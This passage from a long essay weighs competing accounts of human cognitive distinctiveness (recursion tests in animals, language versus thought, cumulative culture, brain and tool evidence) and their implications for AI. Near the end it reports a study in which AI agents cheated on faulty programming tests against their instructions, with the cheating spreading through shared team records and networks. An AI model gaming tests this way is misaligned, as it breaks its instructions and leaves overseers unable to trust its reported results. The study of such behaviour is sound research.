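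A subject who had grasped the pattern would nest one pair inside the other, as in ( [ ] ), while one who had learned only that opening brackets come first would produce crossed answers such as ( [ ) ] as often as nested ones. Liao, Brecht and colleagues repeated the test with two crows (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022).

| Subjects | Nested | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 93% | at most 7% |
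| Tsimane' adults (Bolivian Amazon) | 63% | 22% |
| US children aged 3 to 5 | 43% | 17% |
| Macaques, first test | 26% | 28% |
| Macaques, after more training | 25% | 10% |
| Crows, first test | 38% | 18% |

Random touching would produce nested answers about 8 percent of the time. The Tsimane' had little schooling and the children couldn't read, so familiarity with brackets doesn't explain their results. At first the macaques did no better than they would have by following the position rule, even though they had practiced each training list for well over 1,000 trials on average. After two more lists, two of the three preferred nesting. Only one, Beyoncé, reliably preferred it with completely new brackets.

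Children who could remember longer strings of digits also nested more often. Ferrigno and colleagues, who include Cantlon and Piantadosi, think working memory may explain part of the difference between species, as the capacity theory predicts. Memory accounted for only 17 percent of the variation among about two dozen children, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The psychologist Arnaud Rey told Scientific American that simple associations could explain the crows' behavior. In training, the inner opening bracket was always followed directly by its partner. An animal could start with two opening brackets, follow the second with its usual partner, and produce a nested answer without understanding nesting. Liao and colleagues had tried to rule this out by using lists of three pairs. Some of their new lists left out the pairs that had been innermost in the three-pair training, so that training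 had never shown an opening bracket in these lists directly followed by its partner. But some of the pairs in these lists had been innermost in the earlier two-pair training, so the crows could have learned those links then. Across all the lists that combined pairs from the same position in training, the crows nested 31 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent expected by chance. Chomsky was still not convinced that either study shows animals understand recursion, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

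He has a reasonable case, because nobody tested the animals on deeper nesting than they had trained on, and the key property of Merge is that it has no fixed depth. But the crows are a problem for his theory either way. If they can't really process nested structures, then people can't infer much from bracket tests, including the ones that humans pass. If they can, then a crow can learn nesting from at least 100 trials with mealworms as a reward, and something else must explain the human advantage.

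### An ape with English and children without it

Kanzi, a bonobo, provides the best test of what an ape can do with a human language. He learned symbols on a keyboard while researchers were trying to teach them to his mother, and he also learned to understand spoken English. When experimenters gave him about 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd, he carried out 72 percent correctly, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl.

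The capacity theory attributes Kanzi's trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly" to the number of things he had to remember. The linguist Robert Truswell suggests instead that Kanzi couldn't treat "the peas and the sweet potatoes" as one unit, an ability that Merge would provide. Truswell found that Kanzi got fewer than a quarter of such requests right, while the girl got about two thirds. Since the two did about equally well overall, the difference looks more like a specific gap than a generally weaker memory. However, there were fewer than 20 of these requests, and they involve more objects than many of the others.

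Wild bonobos also combine their calls. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that some combinations have a meaning built from the meanings of their parts, and that in some of these one call modifies the other. But these combinations were pairs, and there was no sign that bonobos use a pair as part of a larger combination.

Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language, which no ape has done. Before the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from each other and used improvised gestures at home. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of them together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, and the children developed the sign language among themselves. Younger children who joined later made it more systematic.

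Ann Senghas and her colleagues observed one of these changes by asking signers to describe a cartoon cat rolling down a hill. Hearing people who gesture this usually show the rolling and the descent in one movement, and so did many of the oldest signers. Signers who entered the community later tended to make one sign for rolling and another for down, which they could then use in other combinations. The children must have brought some tendency to break messages into parts and recombine them, because they were not copying this from adults. But a full grammar took a community and several waves of learners, which a theory based on one brain and one mutation doesn't explain.

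### Thinking without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue against the thinking view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Their evidence concerns a set of brain areas, mostly in the left half, that respond to the meanings of words and the structure of sentences, whether people hear, read, speak or write them. In brain scans, these areas show little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes, because those tasks use other networks.

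Studies of people with brain damage support the same conclusion. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after an injury such as a stroke, can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what others think. Some people with intellectual disabilities have nearly typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any kind of thought that researchers have tested.

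This is strong evidence that adults don't think in sentences, but weaker evidence about how they learned to think, because people with aphasia had language while they were growing up. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore turn to deaf people who spent years with little or no access to language. These people can still learn mathematics and reason about relations, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

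Jennie Pyers and Senghas found that the oldest signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language, who had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, often failed tests of recognizing that someone else holds a false belief, even as adults. Younger signers passed. Two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and their scores had improved. The groups were small, and more conversation might have helped the older signers as much as the new signs did. Still, language seems to help people develop an ability that they can later use without it.

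Chomsky's supporters can say that brain-scan studies measure the wrong thing. *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (Watumull, 2024) replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts and doesn't merely express them. Merge might also operate in arithmetic and planning, outside the brain areas that process sentences. But then Merge would be a general ability to combine ideas, which language happens to use, and there would be little reason to say that language made the difference.

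This evidence fits the sharing view better. Fedorenko and colleagues think language transformed our species by letting people pass on what they had learned, so that knowledge could build up over generations. That would explain why language could matter so much even if it isn't needed for thinking.

### What language models add

Language models offer a new kind of evidence, because they learn grammar without anyone building Merge into them. A model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. Its architecture lets it relate any word to earlier ones but contains no rules about nouns, verbs or clauses. It still learns to write grammatical sentences with nested clauses, so a specialized grammar faculty is not the only way to acquire a grammar.

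It may still be how children do it. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words, roughly 100,000 times as much. Researchers have tried to close this gap through the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on 100 million words or fewer. Given a pair of sentences, the best entries pick the grammatical one more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So models can learn most of grammar without a huge quantity of text, although these models were often trained on the same text many times.

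Chomsky has objected that language models would learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and so can't tell us anything about human language. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English with its word order scrambled or with rules that depend on counting words. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to 12 languages and found that a small model could mostly, but not perfectly, separate real languages from impossible ones. The models thus have some bias toward real languages, even without a grammar module.

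None of this explains where grammar came from, since every text a model learns from was written by people who already had it. The Nicaraguan children had no such text. A closer comparison would test whether a group of models that have never seen a language would invent one with nested clauses.

### Has AI already passed this threshold?

If language was the decisive step for humans, AI has largely taken it, since models were writing fluent paragraphs by 2020. AI learning to use language is therefore not a reason to expect a future jump.

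Fluency did not give language models general intelligence. The models of 2020 could write complex sentences about arithmetic and still get simple sums wrong, which is what we would expect if, as Fedorenko and colleagues argue, language is separate from thought. Later models became far better at mathematics and programming, even though their grammar had little room left to improve. This is evidence against the idea that Merge, or anything that does the same job, is enough to produce the rest of human ability. The test is not clean, because the models learned a large part of humanity's written knowledge along with the grammar.

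On the sharing view, AI may have only partly crossed the threshold. A model can read almost anything people have written down, which no ape can do. But when it works out something new in one conversation, it usually can't use it in the next unless someone saves the result or trains a model on it. The remaining gain would come from AI systems that reliably share what they learn with each other.

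## The case that accumulated culture made the difference

If language mattered mainly because it let people pass on what they had learned, the inherited knowledge may be what makes humans capable, and language may be only one way to pass it on. Several researchers think the main human advantage is cumulative culture, the stock of techniques that each generation inherits and improves. They include the anthropologists Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and the biologist Kevin Laland, though their emphases differ.

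Such techniques can work well even when nobody fully understands why. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory research, describes experiments in which chains of people passed on and modified objects such as paper airplanes and baskets. As long as people copied the successful changes, results could improve from one "generation" to the next even when they didn't really know why those changes helped. Given enough time, a group of ordinary thinkers could develop an excellent boat in the same way.

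### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Henrich thinks culture came early enough to drive the growth of the human brain, rather than arising only after large brains had evolved. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, he attributes the brain's threefold expansion over the last two million years to the need to acquire, store and organize cultural knowledge.

Once a group knows how to cook or which plants are medicinal, people who learn well from others would benefit more from living in it than poor learners, and so leave more children. Their descendants could learn and remember more, so the group's stock of knowledge would grow and make learning well even more valuable. Henrich sees signs of this feedback in the human body. Cooking partly digests food before people eat it, and humans have smaller stomachs than expected for a primate of their size.

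These examples make it plausible that culture changed human bodies, but they don't show that it enlarged the brain. Cases like Franklin's expedition, which Henrich also cites, show that people now depend on culture. They are much weaker evidence about our ancestors two million years ago, when there was far less knowledge to inherit.

Muthukrishna and colleagues used computer simulations to find out when the feedback could start. This depended on transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly. If most of the simulated animals already learned from each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 85 percent. If most began by learning alone, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be nearly 100 percent, because an animal gains little from copying well when its neighbors know nothing worth copying.

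The exact percentages don't matter much, because the researchers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning. But the simulations suggest that the feedback better explains why human brains kept growing than why the process began.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Tomasello's version of the theory predicts that small children will differ from apes first in their social skills, because they need those skills to learn everything else. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

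Every subject did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. In the social tasks, subjects had to follow someone's gaze, for example, or solve a problem after watching a person solve it. These were the average percentages of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
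|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have led on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and exchanging knowledge with them.

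The contrast is probably less sharp than the averages suggest. Subjects could score by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but on only two of the six social ones, and lucky guesses make species look more alike. The social average also depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration, which each subject tried only three times. Without that task, the children would still lead the chimpanzees, but by 69 percent to 49 percent. The demonstrators were all human, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no evidence that this mattered.

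The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The results also do not refute the capacity theory. Herrmann and colleagues mostly measured what their subjects could do within a few trials, and two species can start out equal and then learn at very different speeds. In the oddity experiments of the 1960s, children only slightly older than those in Herrmann's study learned about 11 times as fast as chimpanzees.

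### A puzzle box in three stages

Cumulative culture requires learners to build on what they copy, so copying one demonstration isn't enough. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

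Of 35 children tested in groups, 15 reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and none of the capuchins did in 53 hours. Chimpanzees in other groups did not do much better after watching a trained companion complete all three stages.

The children treated the box as a shared project. They told each other what to do 23 times and gave away stickers 215 times, while the apes and monkeys did neither. All 15 children who finished had received instruction or gifts or had mostly copied others, and none of the 11 children without such support finished. Dean and colleagues also checked whether theft or dominant animals hogging the box could explain the apes' failure, and found no sign of either.

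This seemed to show that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference, but nobody had tested children on their own. In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each, and nine reached the final stage.

Only 16 of the solitary children solved the first stage, compared with 27 in the groups. But of those who did, about 56 percent went on to finish, whether they worked alone (9 of 16) or in groups (15 of 27). Reindl and colleagues suggest that being in a group may mainly have made children more willing to try the box.

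These results fit poorly with the cultural account. A quarter of the children managed alone, in 20 minutes, what one chimpanzee in 33 managed after 30 hours in a group. That looks like a difference in individual ability. The comparison isn't fair to the chimpanzees, since the children had probably seen many buttons and dials before and an adult was encouraging them. Still, the box experiment is weak evidence that children need each other's help to outdo apes.

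Reindl and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to researchers using two definitions of cumulative culture. Some count any gradual improvement through copying. Others also require a result that no individual could invent alone, and the puzzle box doesn't meet that requirement. The stricter definition is the relevant one for explaining science and technology, which no one could reinvent alone even in a lifetime.

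### Why slightly better copying could matter so much

Chimpanzees do learn from each other, so the cultural account has to explain why their traditions stay simple. One answer is that they don't copy accurately enough. Suppose one individual passes a skill to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on, and each copy succeeds with probability p. Counting the copy that finally fails, the chain lasts on average

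1/(1 − p) steps.

A chain of copying lasts 10 steps at 90 percent fidelity, 20 at 95 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. Going from 50 to 55 percent lengthens it only from 2 steps to 2.2, so the same small gain in learning helps a species far more if it already copies well.

The effect on technology is larger still, because an improvement has to arrive before the chain breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful learner has a 5 percent chance of improving the skill. The chance of an improvement before the skill is lost is then

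0.05p / (0.05p + 1 − p),

which is 31 percent when p is 0.90 and 49 percent when it is 0.95. If a technology takes ten improvements in a row, the worse copiers will get there about once in 120,000 attempts and the better ones about once in 1,300. A gain of five percentage points in copying has made the technology about 90 times as likely.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's stock of skills. The group starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At each step it invents another basic skill, combines two of its skills, modifies one or loses one. It tends to lose the less useful skills first. A higher rate of loss represents lower fidelity, because skills that learners copy badly disappear sooner.

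After 5,000 steps, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in how rich the groups' cultures were. The rate of combining skills explained 30 percent when considered on its own, and the rate of inventing new ones made no significant difference. Cumulative culture appeared only when losses were at most half of all events, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50 to 40 percent.

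Much of that jump follows from simple arithmetic. If a share L of events are losses and every other event adds a skill, the stock changes on average by

1 − 2L skills per step.

The jump happens because L crosses a threshold at 0.5. At L = 0.6 the stock of skills shrinks until almost nothing is left, at 0.5 it has no tendency to grow, and at 0.4 it gains one skill every five steps, or about 1,000 over the whole simulation.

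Lewis and Laland note that there were no data on how accurately different species copy, so we can't use the model to work out where real species fall relative to the threshold. Chimpanzees might be just below it or far below it.

A single fidelity for a whole species is also misleading, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to learn than building a house, so each skill has its own threshold, and a species could pass them one at a time. Suppose a group keeps a skill only if learners copy all of it correctly at least 90 percent of the time. If they get each step right 98 percent of the time, the group can keep skills of up to 5 steps. At 99 percent the limit is 10 steps, and at 99.5 percent it is 21. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of the longest skill, so progress is steady rather than sudden.

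This objection is weaker when skills depend on each other. A group that can't keep a fire going can't make pottery or work metal either, so getting one skill past its threshold may make many others possible. How suddenly culture starts to accumulate therefore depends on how closely real skills are connected, which is hard to measure.

### Small populations and lost skills

A large population can make up for poor copying. If five people try to learn a skill and each has an even chance of succeeding, all five will fail about one time in 32. With ten learners, that falls to about one time in 1,000.

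In 2004 Henrich used a version of this idea to explain changes in Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools at the older sites but not at those from the last few thousand years, and the islanders also seem to have stopped eating fish. Henrich argued that the island's population of a few thousand was too small to maintain the hardest skills.

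In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but learners vary, by an amount β, and occasionally one surpasses the model. In a group of N learners, average skill changes each generation by about

β(0.58 + ln N) − α.

A group needs about 4,500 learners to maintain a skill if α is nine times β, but only about 1,700 if α is eight times β. Slightly better copying greatly reduces the number of learners needed, and a group that shrinks below that number will slowly lose the skill even though nobody has become less intelligent.

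Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have given up bone tools and fishing to spend their time on something better, such as hunting seals. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that the evidence linking population size to past changes in technology is weak. But according to Harvard Magazine, Henrich points out that larger Pacific islands had more sophisticated fishing tools, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes experiments in which larger or partly connected groups were more likely to accumulate improvements. Population size probably matters, but the Tasmanian case is too ambiguous to show how much.

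### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learn what they can't invent

Two experiments published in 2024 challenged the view, which many researchers had held, that only humans can learn from others a skill too hard to discover alone.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues gave bees a box with sugar water inside. To reach the sugar water, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Moving the blue tab alone earned no reward. Three colonies had access to the box for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened it.

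The researchers then trained several bees by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab, but training still took about two days. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a trained one, and five of them learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues report that chimpanzees likewise learned from trained companions a skill they had failed to work out for themselves.

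In both experiments, humans invented the skill. Without a trainer, the bees would have had nothing to copy, and nobody saw them add a third step. The experiments show that animals can preserve a skill they couldn't invent, which is necessary for cumulative culture but not sufficient.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman go further in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They argue that other animals also accumulate changes and sometimes copy very accurately, but that human culture is special because it doesn't run out of things to add. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes home when newcomers kept replacing experienced birds. The pigeons can't shorten a route any further once it is a straight line, but people can keep building new tools out of existing ones indefinitely.

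If Morgan and Feldman are right, transmission fidelity can't be the whole explanation. Better copying would help bees keep the skills they have, but they would still need a way to invent more. Lewis and Laland's simulation doesn't address this problem, because it lets every group keep modifying and combining skills almost without limit. Morgan and Feldman suspect that other animals have trouble holding long, nested sequences of goals in mind. If so, human culture would depend on something very like the individual abilities that the capacity and language theories try to explain.

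### What made humans able to sustain culture

Some of the difference may come from how people copy. Laland and Seed describe experiments in which humans copied steps that obviously did nothing, such as tapping a box before raking out a reward, while chimpanzees left them out. Copying every step is safer for someone who has to learn a complicated technique without knowing why it works, even if it seems foolish with a simple box.

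*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists other abilities that may have made human copying more accurate, including sharing attention with a teacher, understanding what others think, tolerating their company, and language. Each of these could have helped the others develop. Henrich told Harvard Magazine that language probably developed gradually, as a few gestures made it easier to teach things, including more gestures.

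*The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) puts more weight on how people lived. Hunter-gatherers often move between camps and cooperate with people who aren't relatives, so a good idea can spread far beyond the family that had it. Migliano and Vinicius argue that teaching and accurate copying evolved as adaptations to this kind of society.

Other species may lack cumulative culture because accurate copying is hard to evolve. According to the model in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), crude copying can evolve when animals seldom learn by themselves and find doing so burdensome, and it persists best when the problems are easy. Accurate copying evolves only under stricter conditions. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* reports Denton and colleagues' proposal that there are several separate barriers to accumulating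 culture. If so, the shift to cumulative culture could look sudden once the last barrier was gone.

The cultural account is strongest at explaining why people today can do so much more than ancestors who had similar brains. It is less convincing about why chimpanzees never started accumulating culture. Its best answers involve differences in attention, memory, language or social life, so it is incomplete without at least one of the other accounts.

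### What this would mean for AI

People took thousands of generations to build up the knowledge that a language model receives in a single round of training. If that knowledge is what made humans powerful, AI has already had much of the benefit, and further gains would have to come from knowledge that nobody has recorded yet. The AI researcher Quintin Pope uses this point to argue that the sudden jump in human abilities isn't a reason to predict one in AI.

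AI systems could still accumulate new knowledge much faster than people do. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011) points out that as human culture becomes more complex, each generation must spend more effort learning what is already known, which limits how much it can add. AI models largely avoid this relearning because a developer can copy a trained model's parameters exactly. A thousand copies can start work with everything the original had learned. In the arithmetic above, p would be 1, so the chain would never break.

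Combining what those copies later learn separately is harder, because saved notes and further training are both less exact than copying the model.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some evidence of how behavior passes between AI agents, which are models that use tools and work with little supervision. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass every test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents who saw in the team's shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Not every model was susceptible; Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

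The behavior also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents posted no warnings, 30 percent of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first appeared. People also tend to copy whatever seems to succeed, so a group of them can pick up harmful habits as easily as useful ones.

But the habit didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In another experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so less than a fifth of the effect passed through the notes.

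This is evidence that behavior spreads among agents, but not that it accumulates, because Vaid did not test whether later agents improved on earlier cheats. The low figure for notes may also understate how well agents could pass on something useful, since an agent that has broken a rule might not write down how. A better test would pass a hard project through a long series of fresh agents and compare the result with what one agent could do alone with the same compute. Reindl and colleagues showed how much such a comparison can change the interpretation.

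If AI agents began to accumulate knowledge reliably, the gain could be sudden even if no individual model had improved. As in Lewis and Laland's simulation, a stagnant stock of knowledge could start to grow if agents lost slightly less of what they learned. Agents can also finish their work and hand it on within hours, whereas a human generation takes decades. Tests of single models would not detect this change, so forecasters would also need to measure how much of one agent's discovery its successors can use.

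## How sudden the human change was in the fossil and archaeological record

The argument that AI will improve suddenly depends partly on the premise that humans did. We can test that premise against fossil skulls, which show how big our ancestors' brains were, and against the tools, hearths and ornaments they left behind. These two kinds of evidence give different dates for when people became like us. Longrich explains in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* that our brains, which we study through skulls and genes, may have become modern before our culture, which we study through artifacts.

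Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reviews the dates for tools and fire. (Hominins are humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, list brain volumes by species, and *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* gives dates for modern brain size and shape. Together with a few other sources, they give this sequence:

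| Change | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Earliest hominin skull, about 365 ml (chimpanzees average 405 ml) | 7 million |
| Flaked stone tools | 3.3 million |
| Brains begin to grow much faster | about 2.1 million |
| Hand axes | 1.8 million |
| Tools too complex for one person to reinvent | 2 million to 600,000 |
| Use of fire | 1.5 million to 780,000 |
| Wooden spears | 400,000 to 300,000 |
| Brain size within today's range | 300,000 |
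| Brain shape within today's range | 100,000 to 35,000 |
| Shell beads and engraved patterns | 100,000 to 75,000 |
| Carved figures | 40,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 to 11,000 |
| Industry | about 250 |

Some ranges are wide because the evidence is ambiguous. Early traces of fire may come from natural fires, for example, and Key considers the use of fire certain only by 780,000 years ago. The first use of anything also probably predates the oldest find. Key uses the gaps in age between the oldest sites to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, 600,000 years before the oldest tools we have.

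### Did brains grow gradually or in jumps?

Researchers disagree about whether brains grew gradually or in short bursts separated by long periods without change. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 skulls. They split each skull's age into the average age of its species and how much earlier or later the individual lived. If brains had grown only in jumps between species, later species would have had larger brains, but later members of the same species would not.

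They found that, relative to body size, later members of a species tended to have larger brains, but later species had no further increase beyond this trend. Lineages that had split more often into new species did not have larger brains either. Brain size grew faster within more recent species, and fastest within Neanderthals.

Püschel and colleagues had no body mass for 184 of the skulls, so they gave each one a random value from the range for its species. In the larger species, they also matched for period and region. In the smaller ones, the random values could hide a trend toward bigger bodies, and some of the apparent brain growth might just reflect that trend. This weakness is less of a worry because another way of filling in the missing values gave the same result.

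Tattersall and colleagues argue that brain growth was irregular and happened separately in at least three lineages. They also think researchers recognize too few hominin species. If they are right, what looks like growth within one species could be smaller-brained species being replaced by larger-brained ones. Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and got the same result, but they couldn't include species that nobody has identified.

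Even if every species appeared with its brain already at full size, the increase from an ape's brain to ours took several steps. Tattersall and colleagues give average brain sizes of 446 milliliters for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 609 for *Homo habilis*, 825 for *Homo ergaster*, 959 for *Homo erectus*, 1,227 for *Homo heidelbergensis* and 1,499 for early members of our own species. The largest percentage increase between successive averages is 37 percent, from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo habilis*.

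The growth was still fast by earlier standards. In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, Weber (2023) fitted straight lines to the cranial capacities of 193 skulls and found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago. Fitting straight lines to a smooth acceleration would also produce a break somewhere, so the date may not mark any special event. Average cranial capacity rose from 454 milliliters in hominins before *Homo* to 1,443 in Neanderthals and modern humans. This increase took about 1.8 million years, but would have taken about 26 million at the percentage growth rate of the previous five million years.

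At 25 years per generation, brains grew by about one milliliter every 73 generations. This growth was sudden compared with earlier evolution, but far too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

### When tools became too complex to reinvent

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone tools by counting the steps needed to make them. For comparison, they estimated how many steps are possible without cumulative culture, using the tools of other primates, experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers, and random flaking. The range was one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

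Courthouse News (2024) reports that the earliest stone tools took two to four steps to make, and that this did not change for about 1.5 million years. Tools made between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later tools took five to 18. Paige and Perreault take this later range as evidence that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

The date depends heavily on what the stone tools are compared with. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige's 2022 thesis, compared nearly 1,200 collections of tools with other primates' tools and random flaking, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. The later study also used tools made by human beginners, which may have set a higher threshold for inferring cumulative culture. Paige warned in the thesis that sites from the last million years are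 overrepresented. More sites mean more chances of finding an exceptionally complex tool, so the maximum complexity found could rise even if typical tools stayed the same.

Two lags in the record favor different accounts of why humans became so capable. The first is that stone tools appeared more than a million years before brains began to grow quickly. Tattersall and colleagues call toolmaking arguably the most consequential cognitive innovation in human evolution, and hominins first made tools with brains little larger than a chimpanzee's. This fits the idea that new behavior came first and made larger brains worth having, perhaps because tools gave access to meat and marrow.

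The other lag favors the neuron account. If cumulative culture began only 600,000 years ago, most brain growth had probably already happened, so accumulated knowledge can't have caused it. This conflicts with Henrich's view that culture drove the expansion over the last two million years. He could reply that the number of steps in making a stone tool doesn't measure knowledge of plants, hunting and fire, or he could prefer Paige's earlier date. Brains also grew faster in later species, as we would expect if brains and culture were driving each other.

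### The supposed revolution 50,000 years ago

Many archaeologists used to think that modern behavior appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* describes the archaeologist Richard Klein's version of this view, which attributes the change to genetic mutations that affected the brain. Like Chomsky's single mutation for Merge, this would be a small biological change with enormous effects.

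McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued that human behavior only seemed to change suddenly because researchers had paid too much attention to Europe. People in Africa had made bone tools, traded over long distances, hunted particular animals and used pigments tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. These practices also appeared at widely separated places and times, whereas a single mutation should have produced them together. On this view, modern behavior developed gradually in Africa and seemed sudden elsewhere because people brought it with them.

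Later finds strengthened the case against a revolution 50,000 years ago. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* dates pierced shells to around 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa to around 80,000. But Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, found that progress was uneven. Innovations appeared at different times in different parts of Africa and lasted for different lengths of time, and there were long periods in which little accumulated.

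Local conditions seem to have mattered a lot. *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change* (Ziegler, Simon and colleagues, 2013) reports that bursts of innovation in South Africa coincided with rapid shifts to a wetter climate. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* reports that people at Mieso in Ethiopia were still making the older kinds of tools about 60,000 years after newer ones had appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa.

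Scerri and Will think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that what they did with those abilities depended largely on population size and contact between populations. This favors the cultural account, especially Henrich's argument that small or isolated groups lose skills.

Those who believe in a sudden change can limit their claim to symbolic thought. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* argues that making blades, grinding pigment and gathering shellfish are economic activities, which people could have done without it. Tattersall and colleagues think people whose brains could already support symbolic thought probably acquired it by inventing language. The beads and engravings suggest that this happened well before 50,000 years ago, but they can't show how quickly.

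A lack of symbolic objects is even harder to interpret, because body paint, songs and wooden carvings rarely survive. Stibbard-Hawkes quotes the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who finds it unlikely that people would have made art only in perishable materials and never in bone or stone. That's a reasonable guess about a whole continent over 100,000 years, but it's weak evidence about whether a particular group could talk.

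### Neanderthals and hominins with small brains

The fair comparison for Neanderthals is with members of our species who were alive at the same time. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 milliliters, compared with 1,330 for people today, so their lack of cities and computers can seem to contradict the neuron account. But they died out about 40,000 years ago, when our species hadn't built any cities either.

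Paige found no qualitative difference in complexity between Neanderthals' stone tools and those of modern humans from the same broad period. *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities* lists Neanderthal burials, stone tools fixed to handles, and ornaments made from shells and the talons of large birds, all from broadly the same time as similar developments in Africa. But researchers still dispute some Neanderthal ornaments, and *Expanding the causal menu* says that archaeologists broadly agree on some interesting technological and symbolic differences between the two species.

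The neuron account predicts that species with brains of similar size will make similar tools. Such similarity is harder to explain with any theory in which our species alone had a crucial mutation. The organization account has some support, because the shape of our brains kept changing long after they reached modern size, during roughly the period when beads and engravings became more common. However, Neanderthals seem to have made ornaments without brains of our shape, so the new shape can't have been necessary for those.

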